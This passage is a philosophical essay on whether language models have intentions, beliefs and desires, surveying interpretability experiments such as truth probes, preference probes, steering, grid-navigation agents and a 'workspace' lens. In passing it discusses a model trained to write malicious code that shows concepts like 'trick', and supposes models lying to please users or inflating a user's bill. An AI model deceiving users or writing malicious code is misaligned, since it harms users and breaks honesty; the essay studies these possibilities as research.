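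Lindsey describes the model as checking its earlier "intentions", but also as checking its earlier predictions of the next word, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A model that only compared a word with its own prediction would call unlikely words accidents and likely words deliberate. The added direction might also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" seemed a natural response whether or not the model had any record of having been about to say it. Lindsey also acknowledges that he used very few versions of the prompt, that the models never encounter this kind of intervention in training, and that the directions may represent more than the word's meaning.

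The network receives no sign of whether a word came from a random draw or from a researcher. If the system had drawn "bread" by an unlikely chance, the text and every activation would have been the same, so the model would have been exactly as likely to call the word an accident. Someone who thinks that the draw is the decision could say the model was right to disown the planted "bread" because nobody sampled it, but the model could not have been responding to that fact. If its answer tracks anything like an intention, it tracks how well the word fits what was in the activations before it, whether or not the word was sampled.

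## Do beliefs and desires stand behind any of these states?

A state could direct what a model writes, rule out alternatives and last until the task was done, and still not be an intention on the causal theory of action, because the theory also requires intentions to come from beliefs and desires. Larry intended to visit Gus because he wanted a haircut and believed that Gus would give him one. If a surgeon had produced the same intention with an electrode, Larry would have walked to the same shop, but not because he wanted a haircut.

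### Joint causation in a tool call

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, and the model can call a weather tool. For the call to be an action done for a reason, the model needs something like a belief that the tool will supply the forecast and something like a desire to give the user what they asked for. Neither gives the model a reason to call the tool without the other, and the two must cause the choice together.

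Researchers could test this by changing each state separately. With both in place, the model should usually call the tool, and removing either should usually stop it. So the belief should make more difference when the desire is present:

joint effect = (effect of the belief with the desire) − (effect of the belief without the desire)

A positive joint effect is weak evidence by itself, because two states that each just add to the score for calling the tool can produce one. The same addition changes a probability more when the options have similar scores. Reversing the desire would be a better test. If the model wanted to keep the user from learning the forecast, believing that the tool works should make the model *less* likely to call it. A state that only pushed the model towards calling tools would have the same effect whatever the model wanted.

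The direction used in the steering experiment on tool calls could have contained a belief, a desire, an intention or a habit, so the experiment did not separate belief from desire. In the "baby Shark" example, the steered model wrote that the request was not about volume but turned the volume up anyway. If the written reasoning reflected what the model believed, the steering produced the choice without the belief that would have made it reasonable.

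Beliefs and desires are also hard to tell apart by watching what a model does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A single act therefore fits many combinations of belief and desire. For example, a model that calls the weather tool may want to help and believe the tool is reliable, or it may want to run up the user's bill and believe the tool is expensive.

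### States that resemble beliefs

Much of the research on belief in language models looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have proposed four conditions that a belief-like state should meet, which Millière and Buckner summarise. The state should usually be accurate, and it should cohere with related states, so that a model that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false. The same method of reading the state should work across topics, and the model should use the state to produce its output. The causal theory depends most on this last condition, since a belief with no effects can't be anyone's reason for acting.

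The truth probes that did worse than chance on negated statements were not reading a coherent state. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain the failure. It found two directions related to truth. One tracks truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that mixes the two directions would give a score of roughly

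score = *a* × *t* + *b* × *t* × *p*

The probe works for affirmative sentences, where the score is (*a* + *b*) × *t*, but for negated sentences the score is (*a* − *b*) × *t*, which has the wrong sign whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Researchers who train a probe only on affirmative sentences can't tell how much of each direction the probe has learned.

The evidence for beliefs is better in large models. Friedman and Duede cite work by Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found a clear direction separating true statements from false ones in sufficiently large models, and could change how a model treated a statement by intervening on that direction. But Friedman and Duede see no consensus that such models have beliefs. A probe might have learned to detect what experts widely believe rather than what is true, because the true statements in a test set are usually ones that experts believe.

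They also object that the state might be acceptance, not belief. Someone who accepts a claim acts on it without necessarily believing it. For example, a cook who has heard a vague rumour that a guest is allergic to nuts may plan the meal as if it were true. Beliefs should change with the evidence, while what a person accepts can also change with what is at stake, and current probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether models have beliefs, but a less serious one for the causal theory. The cook still leaves out the nuts for a reason, so an acceptance might take the place of a belief in producing an intention.

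Narrower experiments come closer to showing that something like a belief affects what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using a probe on its activations, researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So the model seems to use its representation of the board. But it learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and Millière and Buckner report no evidence that it simulates future moves in order to win. It has something like beliefs about the board, but no obvious desire that those beliefs help it satisfy.

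*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment by Andreas, Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye on texts that included simple laboratory procedures. They could read from a model's activations whether a beaker was full or empty, even when the text only implied it. After they edited the activations to represent a full beaker as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

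In this experiment, changing what the model represented about the beaker changed which actions it described, in a way that would make sense for someone carrying out the procedure. This is about half of what joint causation requires, because the experiment did not vary the aim. If the next step had called for an empty container, the same edit should have made the model more likely to describe reaching for that beaker.

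The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so, the argument goes, nothing in a finished model could be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the activations do change, since models adjust to corrections and examples in the prompt. They hold that a model could have temporary beliefs in its activations even if the information in its weights doesn't count as belief.

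### States that resemble desires

Desires have received less attention. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report supervised by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, describes a search for them in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers repeatedly gave the model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. They then gave each of 10,000 tasks a score, μ, so that the scores matched the choices as closely as possible:

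P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the standard function that converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The model favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Its preferences were stable, and scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original scores.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the activations just after the model had read that task alone. The model had no choice to make at that point, so the probe could not be detecting an intention to pick one of two tasks. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the model's scores on new tasks.

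A probe could do this by learning that maths problems are popular and then detecting maths problems. To check, the researchers left out one topic at a time during training, and the correlation on the missing topic was still 0.82. They also instructed the model to have new preferences, such as being "passionate about cheese". The probe's readings for cheese-related tasks rose and fell with the model's choices, even though its training had not covered preferences of that kind. A state that only represented a task's subject should not have changed.

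This is good evidence that the probe detects more than a task's subject, but it might still be detecting a description of someone else's taste. A model told to play a character who hates cheese could represent that the character would dislike the task, as a novelist might, without having any state that amounts to dislike. The probe also failed for one character. When the model played a sadist, whose favourite tasks were the harmful ones, the probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the model's choices. A probe that had found a general sense of "I want to do this" should have predicted those choices too.

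To test whether the state affects choices, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. In 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference, this shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 per cent, while random directions had no clear effect. The steering acted on the model's representations of the options, where a desire should act, rather than on its final answer. But the effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked the choices that were easiest to change.

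Butlin thinks desires require more than this. Millière and Buckner explain that he counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers, so he thinks they lack desires. The causal theory doesn't obviously need such a demanding notion of desire. Davidson's pro attitudes can be passing urges, and a waiter who brings a coffee because a customer ordered it has a reason, even though the goal came from the customer.

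### Beliefs, plans and moves in a grid

A study of goals, beliefs and actions together would be more useful to a causal theorist than separate studies of each. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came close to this with GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, that showed walls, the model's position and a goal square, and had it move one square at a time.

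They trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often got the walls wrong. They then treated the reconstructed map as the model's belief about the grid, and asked whether the model's moves would have been sensible if that map had been right.

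On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. We explain people's mistakes in a similar way, as when someone walks the wrong way because she thinks the station is on the left.

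There are two reasons for caution. With only four possible moves, and often two good ones, some mistakes would be optimal on the reconstructed map by chance. The real grid also explained the moves better than the supposed beliefs did, since about 87 per cent of all moves were optimal on it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their method lost information by limiting the probe's output to one square for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

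They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting the next five moves in a row, with 7.3 per cent accuracy compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the early activations seem to contain a rough route, while the later ones are mostly about the next step. But a decoder could also beat guessing if the activations contained only the rough direction of the goal, since the moves would tend to go that way whether or not the model had planned them.

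Patching gave no clear support for a causal role. Changing the position of the goal or the model encoded in the activations affected the model's choices only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the map's tokens or the token just before the move. Patching the map's tokens is close to giving the model a different map. Patching a single layer at positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether these states cause the moves.

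Arghal and colleagues' experiments with keys show how hard it is to separate a belief from a desire. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its bad moves took it towards the key. The model may have wanted the key or believed that it would need one. The researchers suspect that it had simply learned to associate keys with progress in games. If the prompt stated that the key would lock the goal square, a mistaken belief that the key was useful should disappear, while an attraction to keys might persist.

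### Concepts available to many processes

A belief can contribute to many different acts. If I believe there is beer in the fridge, I may open it because I want a drink, or avoid it because I have given up alcohol. A state that could affect only one output would be more like a reflex than a belief. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that some states in Claude models can affect many different outputs. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used to follow the answer "Austin" through Gemma's layers.

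For each layer *n*, the lens measures how a small change in an activation would affect the last layer, at the same position *i* and at later positions *j*:

*J*ₙ = average of (change in last layer at *j* ÷ change in layer *n* at *i*)

The researchers averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. A single prompt would mix what a state generally disposes the model to write with that state's effects in that particular prompt. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₙ and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more disposed to write, now or later.

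The researchers say the directions for these words form a workspace, a term from a theory that the brain makes some of its contents available to many processes at once. The model can report the concepts in this workspace, call them up on request and use them in reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning that it did not write out. They do not claim that the model shares the brain's architecture, and they describe the lens as incomplete, partly because its basic form covers only concepts that fit in one token.

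The lens also detected "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, and the paper describes such words as signatures of the model's intentions. But detecting a concept does not establish a belief or desire. "Trick" could be active because the model wants to trick the user, because it suspects the user of tricking it, or because it has noticed that its code would trick someone. The causal theory needs to distinguish these cases because only the desire to trick someone would make writing malicious code reasonable.

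Another of its experiments provides more evidence about motives. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the workspace. Suppressing those concepts largely undid the improvement. Davidson counted moral principles among pro attitudes, so this is some evidence that the model has a pro attitude that affects its behaviour. To show that this attitude works as a reason, researchers would also have to change what the model believes about its situation. A model that values honesty should withdraw a statement when it comes to represent that statement as false, but not otherwise.

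None of the studies described here follows the whole route from a belief and a desire to a choice. The beaker experiment changed a belief-like state but not an aim, and the study of preferences changed how the model valued tasks but not what it believed about them. Arghal and colleagues looked at both but couldn't change the model's moves by changing the states their probes had read. A full test would need to change each state separately in the same task, reverse the desire to see whether the effect of the belief reverses too, and check that both affect the choice through whatever state looks like the intention.

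### Whose beliefs and desires?

If researchers do find such a route, it may belong to someone other than the model. Andreas argues that language models learn to represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote the text. He describes the writing of ordinary text as a series of steps. A person has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms an intention *I* because of them, and produces an utterance *U*:

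(*B*, *D*) → *I* → *U*

A model is trained only on the utterances. But the unseen steps behind them explain which sentences tend to occur together, so a model that infers those steps will predict the rest of the text better.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of claims, some believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 of the articles, without labels showing who wrote each one. After five claims, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's state with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced that type's claims 89 per cent of the time.

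The network as a whole has no consistent view of this imaginary world, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. For the same reason, Andreas says we should not expect a language model trained on authors who disagree to have beliefs of its own. The beliefs exist only for the particular author it is modelling. But he also claims that these represented states affect the model's text the same way an author's real states affect the author's text.

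Representing an intention usually differs from having one. Napoleon's intention led him to invade Russia, but a historian who represents that intention only writes about the invasion. For a language model this difference nearly disappears, because representing an author's intention to write a hostile review leads the model to write one. A novelist writing a character's letter is a closer comparison, but the novelist also wants to finish the book, and it isn't clear that a model has any such aim beyond the character's.

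The order of events can also differ from the one the causal theory describes. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the system happens to sample "sentient" next, the model has to continue as an author who believes that vegetables can feel. The represented belief follows the word, so it can't have been the reason for the word, though it could be part of the reason for later words.

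A chatbot differs from the network in this experiment because its later training favours one character, the assistant. The workspace paper reports that after this training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the workspace while the model is still reading the user's message. So the assistant's attitudes are in place before it writes anything. The simplest description may be that the beliefs and desires, if there are any, belong to the assistant, and that the network produces them somewhat as a brain produces a person's. But the same network can produce the sadist, and the probe for preferences tracked some changes of character better than others.

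### The tentative case for a psychology

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their main doubt is about action, though they find some encouragement in game experiments. In one, a model proposes how to split a sum of money with another player, and if that player rejects the split, both get nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been the player receiving the offer, as though it had learned from that role.

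Coding agents provide better evidence because they divide a large task into steps, test their work and change course when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to explain this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow the current plan. But they note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training may have produced a mix of separate tendencies instead of a unified set of goals.

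They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in the wording of a request leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a goal by whatever means are available. One reply is that every conversation produces a new agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess in one conversation need not care about a poem written in another. This fits Andreas's picture, but it helps only if behaviour is stable within each conversation, and the contradictory answers in games of twenty questions suggest that it often isn't.

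Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Inconsistent statements would then be evidence of lying rather than a lack of beliefs. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so the suggestion can be tested only with some independent sign of what the model believes, such as a reliable truth probe's reading, that stays the same while the model's statements change.

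### Can one belief be the cause of one act?

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a different worry, that a network may not contain separate beliefs at all. They began from the assumption behind Larry's example, that there is a fact about which of someone's possible reasons caused an act. They described a small network that had learned to classify sixteen simple statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The same connections stored all the statements, so it seemed to make no sense to ask whether one stored statement rather than another had caused a particular answer.

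They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, then people have no beliefs of the kind that everyday explanations assume. A language model is a much larger network of a related sort, so the argument seems to cast doubt on any attempt to identify the belief that led the model to call a tool.

Separate beliefs might still exist in the activations even if the weights store everything together. The swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, suggests that one piece of information can have its own effect on one answer. Ramsey and his co-authors anticipated this kind of reply and objected that beliefs last longer than a pattern of activity, which disappears as soon as the network processes something else.

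That objection is reasonable for beliefs that someone holds for years, but it has less force when we are explaining a single act. Larry knows a great deal about Gus that plays no part in his trip, and the belief that matters is the one that was active when he decided to go. The causal theory may need only a passing belief of the kind that Goldstein and Levinstein allow, if that belief has the right content and effects.

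How separable the active states are remains an empirical question. Researchers could change a model's representation of which U.S. state contains Dallas, or of what a single beaker contains, without disrupting everything else. But in the grid, changing the goal's position had an effect only when they changed it across all layers. Simple facts may have separate representations, while a model's representation of its whole situation may be spread too widely for anyone to isolate the part that explains a particular move.

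### Does an intention need a location?

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, reject the assumption behind all of this, that an intention must be somewhere in the model. On their view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them is the best explanation of its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a related argument, as Millière and Buckner explain. They argue that we can see chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those too. A sceptic can reply that we call it "answering" only because the text looks like an answer, and that whether the chatbot is really answering is in dispute.

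Behaviour can do more than invite a general impression of purpose. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an intention by how the agent's options would compare if circumstances were different. Roughly, an agent who does *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if some other act *a*′ would have been at least as good for the agent, provided that *o* was certain to follow from *a*′ as well:

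value(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed) ≥ value(*a*)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth £10,000 to Bob and the garage £4,000. The fire then gains him £6,000, and doing nothing gains him nothing. If he were guaranteed the money either way, doing nothing would gain him £10,000 and would be better than the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed either way, doing nothing would still gain him nothing and the fire would still be better, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

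The same test works for the weather tool without examining the network's internals. Researchers could put a reliable forecast in the prompt and see whether the model still calls the tool. If it doesn't, it was probably calling the tool to get the forecast. If it does, it may have another aim or none. However, the definition covers only the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future. It could help show what a model is trying to achieve with a tool call, but not whether "rabbit" was already a plan at the line break.

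Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition of intention, the first based on the agent's own view of the world and the second on its behaviour. They prove that the two agree when the agent would act optimally across a range of changed circumstances and adapts its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A model that goes out of its way for a useless key does not meet that condition, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it intends under the first version.

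Friedman and Duede want behaviour to come first for a different reason. They compare researchers who study isolated activations to someone who studies a single ostrich feather and hopes to discover flight. They also question what the rival words in the couplet show. People who have settled on a plan often keep a second one in reserve, and may carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. So the model might have settled on "rabbit" even if "habit" influenced the line. Observing what it does when "rabbit" becomes impossible could help show whether it had.

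A causal theorist can accept most of this. We learn from behaviour which states are worth looking for, and Davidson was both a causal theorist and an interpretationist. The causal theory also allows an intention to be spread across layers and positions, as long as something in the system has the right causes and effects.

The causal theorist should not accept that behaviour alone determines what an agent intends. Suppose Larry wants both the haircut and the cream soda enough to make the trip for either. By Ward and colleagues' test, he intends to get both, because he would have a reason to go unless both were guaranteed at home. Davidson's point was that he may have gone because of only one of these desires. This would never happen to an agent who always took all his desires into account, but it often happens to people, and it may happen to a system as uneven as a language model.

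Millière and Buckner recall a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of possible exchanges. It could call the weather tool whenever a thoughtful assistant would, and not call it when the forecast was already in the prompt. Going by behaviour alone, an interpretationist would have to say that the machine believes the tool works. Language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text they have never seen, but the example shows what a causal theorist would look for inside them. Changing a belief about the tool should alter every choice that depends on it, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter only one reply.
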